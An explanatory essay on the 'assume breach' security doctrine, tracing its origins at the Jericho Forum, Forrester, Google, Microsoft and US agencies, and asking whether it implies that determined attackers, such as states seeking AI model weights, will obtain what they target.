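# "Assume breach" in security engineering, and whether it predicts that attackers will get what they want

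## What "assume breach" means and what is in dispute

"Assume breach" is a rule for designing and running computer systems as if an attacker already has some access. Engineers who follow it put much of their effort into limiting what the attacker could reach and detecting the attacker's movements. Microsoft runs its cloud services by this rule, and US government agencies include it in their guidance. Some people read the rule only as design advice. Others take it as an admission by experts that a determined attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, will eventually get whatever it is after, and they apply this to the files that hold the most advanced AI models.

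### How an intrusion unfolds

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' methods, called ATT&CK, sorted by purpose. The part on company networks had 15 purposes as of October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Most of the dispute concerns a few of them, and an invented case can show how they fit together.

Suppose a group of intruders wants a software company's signing key, the secret number that proves an update comes from that company. The group first needs initial access, which MITRE defines simply as getting into the network, and any way in will do. The most common way is now through a known software flaw. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the telecom company's yearly survey, attributes about 31 per cent of cases to such flaws, which puts them ahead of stolen passwords for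 the first time in the survey's 19 years. Say the group gets in through a salesperson's account. A breach has now happened in the sense used in "assume breach", because an attacker has some unauthorised access inside the system.

The salesperson's account can't read the signing key, so the intruders try privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions than they came in with, such as an administrator's. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, says intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to reach their objective. They gain these permissions by exploiting software flaws and badly configured systems.

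The key is also on a different machine, and the intruders don't yet know which. Lateral movement means moving from the first compromised machine or account to others. MITRE says intruders typically explore the network to find their target, then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. They may install their own remote-control tools along the way, or they may log in with real employees' credentials and use the operating system's own tools, which is harder to spot. Sometimes they can log in without the password itself by presenting the scrambled form in which a computer stores it, a technique called "pass the hash".

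If all this works, the group reaches the server that holds the key, copies the key, and then has to move the copy out of the company's systems, which is called exfiltration. Once the intruders have the key, the company has suffered an asset loss, meaning the attacker has obtained the specific thing the company was protecting. If defenders remove the group while it is still looking for the right server, the company has suffered a breach but no asset loss.

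The gap between breach and loss depends on how much access the attacker starts with. An outsider with a salesperson's password still needs most of the access required to reach the key. If the attacker is a dishonest engineer whose job includes handling the key, breach and loss may be minutes apart.

Ordinary usage blurs the distinction between getting into a system and getting data out of it. Verizon's researchers, whose definitions ASIS International reprints, use "incident" for any event that compromises an information asset and "breach" only for incidents in which an unauthorised party is shown to have obtained data. In the official glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry for "breach" concerns the loss or improper viewing of personal information. Anyone who brings these meanings to "assume breach" will read it as "assume the data has gone", which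 settles the dispute by definition. Security engineers mean the earlier event, when the attacker gets in. In *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), the US National Security Agency's introduction to the subject, the assumption is that an adversary is already present in the environment, with no mention of what the adversary has taken.

### Two designs and one stolen login

Perimeter defence, the older way of protecting a network, tries to keep attackers outside and largely trusts what is inside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare it to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. A strong gateway stops many attacks from the internet, but it does little about someone who has already passed it, and it can't protect staff who work from home or data in a cloud service.

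Rose and colleagues instead propose shrinking the boarding area and putting a checkpoint as close as possible to each gate. This is the idea behind zero trust, an architecture that does not grant access based on network location. It checks each request for each resource, so passing the check for one resource does not give access to another. In their model, a policy engine decides on each request and can consider who is asking, the state of the device, the time and whether the behaviour looks normal for that user. A second component in front of the resource then opens or refuses the connection.

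Suppose an attacker takes over a payroll employee's laptop and can use it as the employee would. The company also has a customer database and a store of source code. Under a pure perimeter defence, both accept the login because the laptop is inside the perimeter, so the attacker can browse them as well as the payroll application. Under zero trust, the employee's role covers only the payroll application. The attacker can still get into payroll, but requests to the database and the code store fail, and each failure is recorded in a log that somebody may read.

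NSA describes two similar cases. If the attacker has only the password and tries it from an unknown machine, the zero trust network denies access. If the attacker controls the employee's own device, NSA accepts that some compromise occurs and expects the damage to stay limited. Both cases describe how a mature installation should behave, and NSA gives no measurements for them. The attacker in the example still got the payroll records, so if those were the target, the better design would have protected the wrong things. The checkpoint itself can also be attacked, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero trust system.

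Zero trust and "assume breach" are easy to confuse because they nearly always appear together. Microsoft lists "assume breach" as one of three principles of zero trust, along with verifying every request explicitly and giving each user only the access they need. But "assume breach" is broader than zero trust, and an organisation can also act on it by practising against a red team, a group authorised to attack its systems as a real adversary would. NIST's glossary entry for "red team" gives the purpose as demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. Microsoft has full-time teams of both kinds, and its red team attacks live systems without warning the engineers who run them.

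### Why AI model weights are the main case

Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs, a definition California put into law in 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone with the full set and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Weights make a clearer test of the dispute than most secrets do, because there is a definite thing to steal and a fairly definite answer to whether someone has stolen it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a developer can isolate weights on secured servers as a discrete digital object, whereas the know-how behind them is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

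A state might want them for the tactical advantage that leading models give in finding software flaws, or to help domestic industry while undercutting American firms, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission by a Georgetown University researcher. Anthropic's Mythos model was not open to the public at the time, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have had to steal it. But Lohn calls China's incentives mixed. Its developers compete mainly on cheap models that anyone can download, its government blocks American AI services, and its officials may fear hidden triggers in foreign systems. Predicting theft therefore requires a premise about the attacker's motive as well as its skill.

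### Three readings of the phrase

On one reading, "assume breach" is a planning assumption, meaning that engineers design as if an intruder is inside, however likely that is. An architect who adds a fire escape is not predicting a fire, so the absence of a fire doesn't prove the architect wrong. Rose and colleagues use wording that fits this reading when they say every machine should act "as if an attacker is present" on the network. The assumption can be a good one even where intruders are rare, if ignoring them would do enough harm.

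"They are probably inside now", by contrast, is a claim about a particular network on a particular day, and investigators could in principle check it. It might well be true of a company with a hundred thousand laptops but false of a single computer in a locked room. NSA comes close to making the claim about networks in general when it says that a breach is "inevitable or has likely already occurred".

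That phrase also contains a prediction, and the disputed reading is that attackers will get what they came for. A forecast of entry sounds much like a forecast of asset loss. O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, a textbook section, presents a 2012 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, as the core of the approach: "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in". Hayden was talking about entry, not about whether the intruder then leaves with a given file. Microsoft is vaguer, and treats "major security events" as a question of when they will happen. A major event could be a theft, so there is some basis for reading that sentence as more than a forecast of entry.

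Unlike these slogans, a forecast of asset loss also has to specify the asset, the kind of attacker, and the time period. For example, "someone will break into an AI company" and "a state will obtain a complete copy of this model's weights within two years" require very different evidence.

### The disputed step

The argument in question is that because "a breach must be assumed", "this asset will be taken". It first treats an instruction to designers as a belief that a breach has happened or will happen. It then treats the loss as following from the breach, skipping everything the intruders in the signing-key story still had to do after they got in.

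The conditional loss probability, P(L|B), is the probability of losing the asset (L) given that a breach has occurred (B). If a breach is certain, the overall probability of loss equals P(L|B). Someone who endorses "assume breach" may even grant that a breach is certain. The dispute is whether they must then also accept that P(L|B) is high.

People who take "assume breach" to predict that attackers will get what they want can point out that an intruder who fails at one entry point can try another, while the defender has to keep watching all of them. Defenders rely on several layers of protection so that no single layer has to stop every attack. Lohn has more recently argued that this strategy breaks down against an AI attacker that never stops probing and learns where the gaps are. In April 2026, Lohn still thought the gain to Chinese intruders was more hypothetical than realised. By October,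 MITRE had added an AI-assisted intrusion into Mexican government systems to its catalogue.

The rule's purpose counts against reading it as a forecast that attackers will get what they want. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* gives containing the damage from a breach as the reason for continuously checking and limiting access, which would make little sense if the damage were already certain. A defender of the forecast can reply that delaying a loss is worth paying for even when nobody can prevent it.

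Several kinds of evidence bear on the inference from "a breach is inevitable" to "attackers will get what they want." The doctrinal texts can show what "inevitable" meant and what the word was applied to, though an agency's choice of words is little evidence of how often intruders succeed. We can use probability theory to test whether the inference is valid. Cryptography can make a stolen file useless to a thief who lacks the key, as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

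Red-team exercises that start inside the network come closer to measuring P(L|B), at least for the systems tested and for attackers working under a deadline and rules. Records of real intrusions involve real adversaries, but the public ones are a skewed sample because victims may never discover the quietest thefts and have little reason to announce failed ones.

ASIS International reports that Verizon's researchers reviewed 22,052 incidents for the year to October 2024 and found confirmed data disclosure in 12,195, or about 55 per cent. That figure is not a conditional loss probability, because Verizon's incidents can include outages in which nobody got inside, and the disclosed data can be any data, whereas the forecast is about one particular thing.

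The last kind of evidence is security plans written specifically for AI weights. The best known is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how developers could protect weights from a range of possible thieves. It sets out five levels of security. Such plans contain specialists' beliefs about what it would take to stop a given attacker, but they aren't evidence that these measures have stopped attackers in practice.

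## How Microsoft and other organisations adopted the rule

"Assume breach" has no single known inventor. A group of British security chiefs, an American blogger, a market analyst and Google all worked out versions of the idea before Microsoft published its own in 2014. Spying was one reason for the idea. Another was that companies wanted staff to work from home and business partners to use their systems, and a security perimeter around the office network made both harder.

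### The Jericho Forum and the leaking perimeter

Engineers have doubted perimeter defence for almost as long as they have had firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a private network and the internet. In 1990 Bill Cheswick wrote that the gateway he had set up for AT&T created a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the argument from there to a 1994 workshop, where internet engineers reported concern that firewalls gave a false sense of security. Companies installed firewalls anyway, partly because maintaining one gateway was easier than configuring thousands of machines properly.

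By the early 2000s even the gateway was hard to maintain. Paul Simmonds, who ran security at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that the company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. The perimeter had more and more holes because partner firms needed to get in and employees needed to reach systems outside. Simmonds compared it to a sieve that catches only the lumps, by which he meant that it stopped only amateur hackers.

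Simmonds and other security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. Howells, in *World without frontiers*, dates the official founding to January 2004, after informal meetings from the summer of 2003. The Forum campaigned for "de-perimeterisation", which meant moving protection from the edge of the network to the individual things worth protecting. Spencer and Pizio found the word in a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail, although Howells credits the Forum with coining it.

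Measham's main example was the cash machine. Some machines keep their banknotes in a canister that sprays them with ink if a thief forces it open. The thief may still break in and take the notes, but can't spend them. Because the machines no longer have to be heavily fortified, the bank can use lighter ones in more places.

In 2007 the Jericho Forum published a list of 11 "commandments" for security planners. It advised them to suit protection to the particular asset, and said that protecting an asset is generally easier the closer the protection sits to it. Firewalls could stay for basic protection. The list ends with the forecast that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". This forecast is about the perimeter becoming less effective as companies change how they work, not about whether thieves will get what they come for. When the Forum closed in November 2013,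 Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared its mission accomplished because the whole industry now understood the idea, without claiming that thefts had fallen.

The wording "assume breach" was in use by mid-2008, when an American security practitioner was keeping a blog about "assuming the breach". In a list of ideas for future talks, the blogger suggested that, since defenders struggled to keep up with attacks, it might be safer to design systems as if attackers already controlled the servers. The blogger noted that the idea still had to be written up.

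Governments had similar ideas. Spencer and Pizio describe a US military design called Black Core, which encrypted data from sender to recipient so that it could safely cross hostile networks. By 2010, the NSA was publicly describing its own version of the assumption. With so many parallel efforts, a search for a single origin is unlikely to succeed.

### Zero trust at Forrester and Google

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, coined the term "zero trust". ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces it to his report of September 2010, and he told the podcast Cloud Security Today that the research had begun in 2008. A footnote in the 2010 report credits the Jericho Forum with the underlying idea.

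*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) is mainly about the threat from insiders. Its main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus and so had access to its clients' passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up let the group keep downloading reports until 2002. The group stole about 30,000 identities, and the credit bureaus never noticed the theft, which was eventually discovered by a customer, Ford's credit company.

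Kindervag's remedy was to assume that all traffic is "threat traffic" until someone has verified it. This works as a default for handling unchecked requests, though it would be absurd as a forecast, because most office traffic comes from people doing their jobs. Checking passwords alone would not have stopped Cummings, whose passwords were genuine, so Kindervag also wanted companies to limit each user to the access their job requires, and to inspect and log what users do with it.

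Google had a more direct reason to change. In mid-December 2009, it detected an intrusion from China, later known as Operation Aurora. Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Ellis recalls in *9 Years After* (2019) that this shocked organisations that had only heard rumours of such attacks.

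The intruders apparently did not get everything they wanted. Google believed that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, and to have seen subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but no messages. Google said this about a month after detecting the attack, while it was still investigating, so the failure is less certain than the theft.

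Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of other users who supported human rights in China. The outsiders had probably tricked these users into giving up their passwords or infected their computers, without breaking into Google. Google did not say whether these were the same attackers. But if attackers can reach an asset by a second route, stopping them on the first may not protect it, which counts in favour of the forecast that determined attackers get what they want.

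Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, says Aurora taught the company that attackers who got past its perimeter defences had wide access inside. Google responded with BeyondCorp, its own version of zero trust. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives more routine reasons for the change. By 2011 employees were working from homes, hotels and buses, and many disliked the VPN, the software that connected them to the office network. Contractors in the office needed only some of Google's systems, and infected laptops regularly came inside the perimeter. Aurora was an important cause of BeyondCorp, but Google had reasons to build it even without the threat of further espionage.

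Ward and Beyer (2014) argue in *BeyondCorp* that engineers should assume the internal network is "as fraught with danger as the public Internet" and build applications accordingly. An engineer in a Google office therefore goes through the same checks as one in a coffee shop. To open the code-review application, the engineer's laptop presents a certificate that identifies it, and the engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. On every request, the system checks that the person belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop, and that Google currently has enough trust in both. A laptop that lacks a recent security update may lose some access.

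Before switching a device to this design, Google monitored it for 30 days to check that more than 99.9 per cent of its traffic would still be allowed. Tishbi and colleagues say it took several years to get most of the basics in place. A company that adopts the rule today may therefore spend years with much of its old network still open to an intruder.

Walker makes the modest and plausible claim that an attacker who breaks into the finished system doesn't get "carte-blanche" to use internal services and data. But, as with the payroll laptop, someone who takes over an engineer's approved machine may pass the same checks as the engineer. In July 2026, Adkins and Ramamoorthy announced a successor in *Going Beyond Zero* (2026). It authorises each action on each resource, instead of opening a whole application at once, whether the user is a person or an AI agent. They report that early versions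 detect misuse of access better, but give no figures.

### Microsoft's 2014 paper on stolen credentials

Microsoft had adopted "assume breach" by July 2014, though people often date its version of the rule to about 2015. *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft, Version 1 and 2* (2014), Microsoft's download page for a white paper that opens with the phrase, gives a publication date of 7 July 2014. In *Red Teaming* (2014), which announced a second white paper on 11 November, Microsoft said the practices had already been in place "for many years" but did not give a starting year. Microsoft therefore probably adopted the rule some years before 2014.

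The July paper covers how intruders use stolen credentials to move around a network. In the signing-key story, the intruders had taken over a salesperson's account. Suppose they also control the salesperson's laptop, and a helpdesk technician has logged on to it to fix a printer. The laptop may still hold the technician's password, or a scrambled form of it, which the intruders can copy. The technician's account works on every laptop in the company, so the intruders can search the others for the credentials of someone with more access, such as a server administrator.

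*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a search through a graph. The points are computers and accounts, and a line joins two points when control of one gives access to the other. Each stolen credential adds lines, and the attacker keeps stealing credentials until a path reaches the target. The path may be nothing like the way employees normally work. It often leads to a domain controller, a server that checks logins for the whole organisation. An attacker who controls that server can control every account and computer that depends on it.

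The conditional loss probability, the chance of losing the asset given a breach, therefore depends partly on design. A patient intruder will probably find any path that old logins have left from the salesperson's laptop to the signing key. Without such a path, stolen credentials aren't enough, and the intruder needs a software flaw or a careless employee to create one.

Jungles and colleagues recommend cutting the paths by sorting administrators into three tiers. Tier 0 covers the domain controllers and anything else that can control them, tier 1 covers the servers, and tier 2 covers ordinary workstations. Each account belongs to only one tier, so a person who looks after both servers and laptops needs two accounts with different passwords. An account from a higher tier may not log on to a computer in a lower one, because an intruder on that computer could capture the account's credentials.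 The intruders who search the company's laptops should then find only tier 2 credentials, which don't open the servers.

The paper compares this to dividing a ship into compartments so that one leak doesn't sink it. The comparison is fair for breaches outside tier 0, but Jungles and colleagues say that if intruders have compromised any machine used to manage a domain, the organisation should consider the whole domain compromised. A breach at tier 0 is therefore close to a loss of any asset the domain controls.

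They also acknowledge that their measures may fail. Even a tightly restricted network may contain a weak link that a determined adversary can use, and containment may then depend on having several layers of obstacles. Administrators who find a secure system tiresome will also look for an easier way to do their work. They promise that attackers will have to work harder to stay hidden and may run into enough barriers to set off an alarm, but they do not estimate how often this will happen.

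### How Microsoft's red and blue teams work

The second white paper, from November 2014, was about Microsoft's cloud services, which many organisations share. Microsoft tested whether its staff could find and remove an intruder by having a red team attack and a blue team defend. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports a talk by John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, who traced the method to the military and said organisations needed to move from "prevent breach" to "assume breach".

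According to Microsoft, the red team's jobs include trying to break the barriers that separate one customer's part of the cloud from another's. The team does not deliberately target customers' own data or applications. It has also built a tool that automatically repeats known attacks, which gives the blue team a steady supply of activity it should detect.

The blue team doesn't know when or how an attack will come, and has to treat it as real. Its members look for traces of the intruder, alert the engineers responsible, and decide which alerts deserve investigation. They then work out how far the intruder has got, and make and carry out a plan to contain or remove them. After each successful red-team attack, the two teams tell each other everything they did, so the defenders can see what they missed.

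Microsoft says that in these exercises the red team checks technical controls, written policies and how people respond. Craig Nelson of Microsoft, interviewed on The BlueHat Podcast (2024), compares a cloud provider to a bank. Security specialists can help engineers design a good vault, but only against the attacks they know about at the time, and then customers start putting things in it. The red team looks for problems in what Nelson calls the "gray space" where different technologies connect.

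The main measurements are of time. Walton aimed to reduce the average times to detect an intrusion and to recover from one. *Understand application penetration testing*, a Microsoft training page, asks whether the blue team detects the attack quickly enough and can evict the attackers. "Quickly enough" depends on the attacker's speed. If the red team needs two days to reach the signing key and the blue team needs three to notice the attack, the red team gets the key before anyone responds. Cutting detection time to one day might prevent that.

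Such a measurement would help estimate the conditional loss probability, at least for the attacks that the red team tries. But neither the 2014 announcement nor Microsoft's current documentation includes any times or success rates. Even a published average could mislead, because a foreign intelligence service might move more quietly than the red team does in a typical exercise.

Microsoft announced an updated version of the white paper on 25 February 2016. In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, Shinder asks companies to consider spending more on detecting and responding to breaches of their high-value assets, relative to preventing attacks. Shinder's argument starts from "the possibility" of a breach that the company doesn't know about, and doesn't depend on such a breach being certain or even likely.

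### Instructions and predictions in Microsoft's wording

Other Microsoft texts are less carefully worded, and some mix an instruction with a prediction in one sentence. In 2019 Microsoft explained how its Cyber Defense Operations Center, which coordinates its response to attacks, follows the rule.

| Microsoft's words | Where they appear | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| "assume this perimeter can be breached" | Jungles and colleagues, 2014 | Planning assumption |
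| "intrusions that will inevitably occur" | Jungles and colleagues, 2014 | Forecast that attackers will get in |
| "assume that a breach has already occurred" | Microsoft's download page, 2014 | Planning assumption |
| a breach "may have already taken place" | Shinder, 2016 | Planning assumption about a possibility |
| adversaries "can and will find a way" through perimeters | Microsoft, 2019 | Planning assumption worded as a forecast of entry |
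| "already compromised" | Microsoft's current documentation | Planning assumption |
| "not as a matter of if, but when" | Microsoft's current documentation | Forecast of "major security events" |

The phrase "already compromised", the most alarming-sounding of these, can't be a literal description. Microsoft applies it to all applications, services, identities and networks, both inside and outside the company. If attackers really controlled all of them, they would also control the blue team's accounts and tools, and the team couldn't respond. The phrase is an instruction to limit how much any one component can do on trust. The stated purpose on the 2014 download page is to "highlight the need for a more mature defense".

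Some of the forecasts are meant literally, though. Jungles and colleagues say that intrusions will happen, and they repeat a saying that there are only two types of company, those that have been hacked and those that don't know it yet. No company could disprove this, since finding no intruder would put it in the second group. Microsoft's current documentation gives a better reason to expect intrusions. It says the strategy "wasn't born from an actual breach" of any Microsoft enterprise or cloud service, but from seeing intruders get into many other organisations that had tried to stop them. Those organisations' experience is decent evidence that break-ins are common, but much weaker evidence of how often the intruders got what they most wanted.

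"Not if, but when" more naturally refers to entry, though it could also cover a theft, because the words just before it are about being ready to deal with breaches when they occur. The 2019 statement is easier to interpret. It is a forecast only of entry, because Microsoft goes on to say that it must then detect the adversary rapidly and evict them from the network.

Jungles and colleagues make a related complaint about threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how an attack might go. Most such exercises stop when the attacker gains administrative access, as if this were "game over". They want organisations to continue past that point, partly because the attacker may still be stopped and partly because a company has to recover and stay in business after a serious loss. Someone who believes determined attackers usually win could accept the second reason.

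Microsoft continued trying to keep attackers out after it adopted the rule. Its current documentation calls preventing breaches a critical part of any organisation's operations. The 2019 text lists updates, multifactor login, encryption, staff training and fences around data centres, and describes administrator privileges that expire automatically after a set time. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* says that companies should continue their preventive work, but that breaches remain possible and "therefore we need to assume" one is present or coming.

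The texts are good evidence of what Microsoft and Google were trying to do, because the tiers, request checks and exercises all fit the stated aim of limiting an intruder who is already inside. They do little to show that the designs work, because both companies sell security products and have reason to describe their defences favourably, and neither compares losses before and after the change. Intruders have since broken into Microsoft, and what they took is a better test of the design than any white paper.

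## What US government guidance assumes and what it tries to protect

The strongest official wording on "assume breach" comes from the US government, which called a breach "inevitable" in two 2021 documents. US guidance also tells designers what to treat as compromised and what they should still try to protect.

### Plunkett's speech and the leaked cables

In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett told a security forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Plunkett headed the NSA directorate that protects national security information. Fox News reports that she wanted designers to assume that no component of a system was safe. She hoped to preserve the availability of the systems and the integrity of their data, but preferred not to call this "security" because she thought nothing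 was secure any more.

Plunkett also predicted that the most sophisticated adversaries would "go unnoticed on our networks". This gives more support than her prediction of entry to the forecast that attackers will get what they want, because an unnoticed intruder has time to try several routes to the asset. Her stated goals don't help much against theft, because a thief can copy a file while leaving the system available and the file intact. But limiting what each account can open still restricts an unnoticed intruder.

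Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA and of national intelligence, went much further at the same forum. He said a third-party inspection of major computer systems had found that every system of consequence had intruders able to "bleed all the information at will". If that was right, the conditional loss probability for those systems was close to 1. But Fox News does not report who carried out the inspection, how many systems it covered, or how the inspectors determined what an intruder could take. McConnell by then worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells security work to the government. He was describing the networks of 2010, and Plunkett's advice was meant to change how people built them.

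Chelsea Manning, the Army private in Iraq who leaked the cables, had permission to use the secure network, which put no further limit on which cables she could read. *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* (Rash, 2010) interprets Plunkett as arguing for compartments, so that a person who gets into the network reaches only "one set of limited data". For example, a soldier in Iraq had no reason to read messages about Russia.

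Rash concedes that monitoring would probably not have caught Manning in the act, because she was an authorised user. Compartments would have protected the cables about Russia but not the ones she needed for her job. Compartments reduce how much one person can take, but whether they protect a particular document depends on who needs to read it.

*Assumption of Breach*, by the security writer Jeffrey Carr, reports that people in government were using that name for the idea by July 2012. Carr had attended a closed meeting where a dozen or more specialists discussed research priorities for the intelligence agencies, four months after a Senate hearing had aired the same assumption. He considered it essential to the approach to get better intelligence about threats and to prevent critical data from leaving the network. He also advised companies to rank their data much as the government classifies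 documents, and to protect it accordingly.

### One request through NIST's design

NIST turned the assumption into a general design in August 2020. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding accurately on each access request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should allow only the access the task requires, a principle called least privilege. Their stated goal is to prevent unauthorised access to data and services.

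The policy decision point judges requests, and the policy enforcement point opens or blocks the route to the resource. The decision point combines the policy engine with a policy administrator, which carries out the engine's decisions. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point also has two parts: an agent, which is a program on the user's laptop, and a gateway directly in front of the resource.

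If an employee in human resources tries to open the staff database, the agent on the employee's laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine can consider the employee's role, the state of the laptop, recent reports of attacks, and any special requirement for this database, such as a second proof of identity.

If the engine approves, the administrator sends the agent and the gateway the details they need to connect, such as a key for this session. An encrypted connection then opens between the laptop and that one database. It closes when the employee finishes, the session times out, or a security alert leads the administrator to cut it off. If the engine refuses, the gateway opens no connection. The administrator's instructions travel over a separate control network that ordinary machines can't reach directly, which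 makes it harder for an intruder on a laptop to forge an approval.

As with the payroll laptop, a thief who controls the employee's machine may still be able to open the staff database, but a change in behaviour can reveal the thief. If the employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, the engine may raise an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. This works only if the engine considers past requests. An engine that judges each request separately could approve all of them, because each one falls within the employee's role.

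A patient thief could stay within the normal range, but at 25 records a day, copying a database of 10,000 records would take 400 days, giving defenders plenty of other chances to notice. Such a limit does little to protect a single small file, such as a signing key, because one approved request may be enough to copy it. The protection for that file has to come from restricting which accounts may open it.

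Rose and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by targeting accounts with access to what they want. The tool that stores the access rules is also worth attacking, because an intruder could use it to identify those accounts. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend giving such tools the most restrictive access rules.

An organisation could adopt a stricter design by cutting a resource off from the network entirely and letting people use it only from a terminal connected to it. Rose and colleagues consider this disproportionate in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. An organisation with an ordinary office therefore accepts some of the remaining risk for the sake of convenience, but the owner of one exceptionally valuable asset might choose differently.

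The guide is less consistent about what the design achieves. In one passage, Rose and colleagues state flatly that the design prevents a compromised account from moving laterally through the network. Elsewhere they say that no organisation can eliminate cybersecurity risk, but that a well-maintained design can reduce it. The second claim is easier to defend, because they also list attacks on the design's decision process.

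### The NSA's three scenarios

The line that a breach is "inevitable or has likely already occurred" comes from the NSA's short introduction to zero trust, published in February 2021. In the full sentence, the NSA writes that the zero trust model "assumes" this, and therefore constantly limits access and looks for suspicious activity. Elsewhere the NSA tells defenders to assume that all devices and infrastructure "may be compromised", which is weaker than saying they are.

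The NSA has factual grounds for expecting attackers to get in. It says that criminals and states penetrate perimeter defences "with regularity", and that some have used their access to harm national and economic security. It does not say how often breaches lead to such harm.

The guidance is meant to protect an organisation's critical data, applications, assets and services. It recommends designing "from the inside out", which means protecting these first and then securing every path to them. A designer who starts with a signing key, for example, has to work out who needs it and how they reach it. If the designer starts at the network perimeter instead, the money may run out before the key is protected.

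The NSA illustrates the benefits with three scenarios.

| What the attacker starts with | What a traditional network often allows | What the NSA expects from mature zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password and an unknown machine | A login with the password alone | The network denies access and logs the attempt |
| Control of an employee's device, or a job inside the organisation | Movement through the network to "vast stores of data" | Some compromise, but limited damage and faster detection |
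| Malicious code inside a trusted product | Full use of the trust that the product enjoys | Tight limits on the product, and probably no connection to the attacker |

The first two are close to the payroll example, but in the second the NSA adds a defence for when an attacker already has access to a file. Encryption and digital rights management (software that controls what people can do with a document) may stop the attacker from using or copying data that the stolen account can open. The NSA says only that these "may offer additional protections".

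The third scenario is harder to defend against because the victim installs the malicious code. Suppose intruders have broken into the maker of a popular network-monitoring tool and hidden code in the tool's next update. The update carries the maker's genuine signature, so customers' machines accept it. Under zero trust, the tool can connect only to approved addresses, so the network will probably block the hidden code when it tries to contact the intruders' server for instructions. Monitoring may also detect any attempt to move to other machines.

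This would make exfiltration harder too, since code that can't reach the intruders' server can't send it files. The protection is weaker when a product needs both the valuable data and internet access to work, as some backup services do. Intruders who control such a product, or the outside service it connects to, may be able to take the data out over a connection that is already allowed.

The NSA is most confident about the stolen password scenario and least confident about the tampered product scenario, where it says the connection "would likely be blocked". It does not predict in any scenario that the attacker will obtain a particular asset. Tests of zero trust networks are better evidence of what happens in practice than these expectations are.

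The NSA also warns that leaders may not pay for the approach, users may find ways round it, and administrators may grow tired of refusing requests by default and "always assuming a breach is occurring". If administrators relax, the agency says, the benefits may shrink badly or disappear. An organisation that adopts the rule but doesn't keep to it may therefore gain little protection.

### From advice to orders

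President Biden made the approach government policy three months later in *Executive Order 14028* (2021). He gave agency heads 60 days to plan a move to zero trust, using NIST's steps where appropriate. Agencies also had 180 days to adopt multifactor login and to encrypt data in storage and in transit, as far as the law on federal records allowed. Civilian agencies had to report which of their unclassified data were the most sensitive and under the greatest threat.

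The order's definition of zero trust repeats the NSA's sentence about an inevitable breach. The drafters evidently copied much of the agency's summary, because the NSA wrote of a combination of "several contextual factors" and the published order cuts that phrase off at "sever".

They also added a sentence of their own to the order, immediately before the one calling a breach inevitable: "If a device is compromised, zero trust can ensure that the damage is contained." Anyone who cites the order as an official admission that attackers get what they want has to leave that sentence out. However, "ensure" is too strong, because neither the NSA's scenarios nor NIST's account of stolen credentials supports a guarantee.

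The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the President's policies, set the detailed goals in its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (January 2022). Agencies had until the end of the 2024 fiscal year to meet them. They were to trust no network implicitly and to treat every application as though anyone on the internet could reach it. Employees would log in to each application instead of to the network, and agencies would consider at least one fact about the device as well as the person's identity when granting access. Agencies would also begin to break their networks into isolated parts.

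Much of the strategy is about keeping attackers out of accounts. A fake login page can trick an employee into handing over both a password and a one-time code, and criminals can automate this cheaply. OMB therefore told agencies to stop accepting one-time codes and approvals by phone call or pop-up notification from their staff, and to use methods that resist the trick, such as government identity cards. It also wanted security rules that would detect and "ultimately block unauthorized access to sensitive information". The word "ultimately" suggests that OMB did not expect agencies to block such access soon.

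The most detailed instructions come from the NSA, whose *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer*, published in January 2026, organises 152 activities from the Defense Department's zero trust strategy. Of these, 91 make up the "target level" that the NSA wants organisations to reach first, with 14 in a discovery phase, 36 in phase one and 41 in phase two. The other 61 belong to an advanced level, for which the agency may write guides later.

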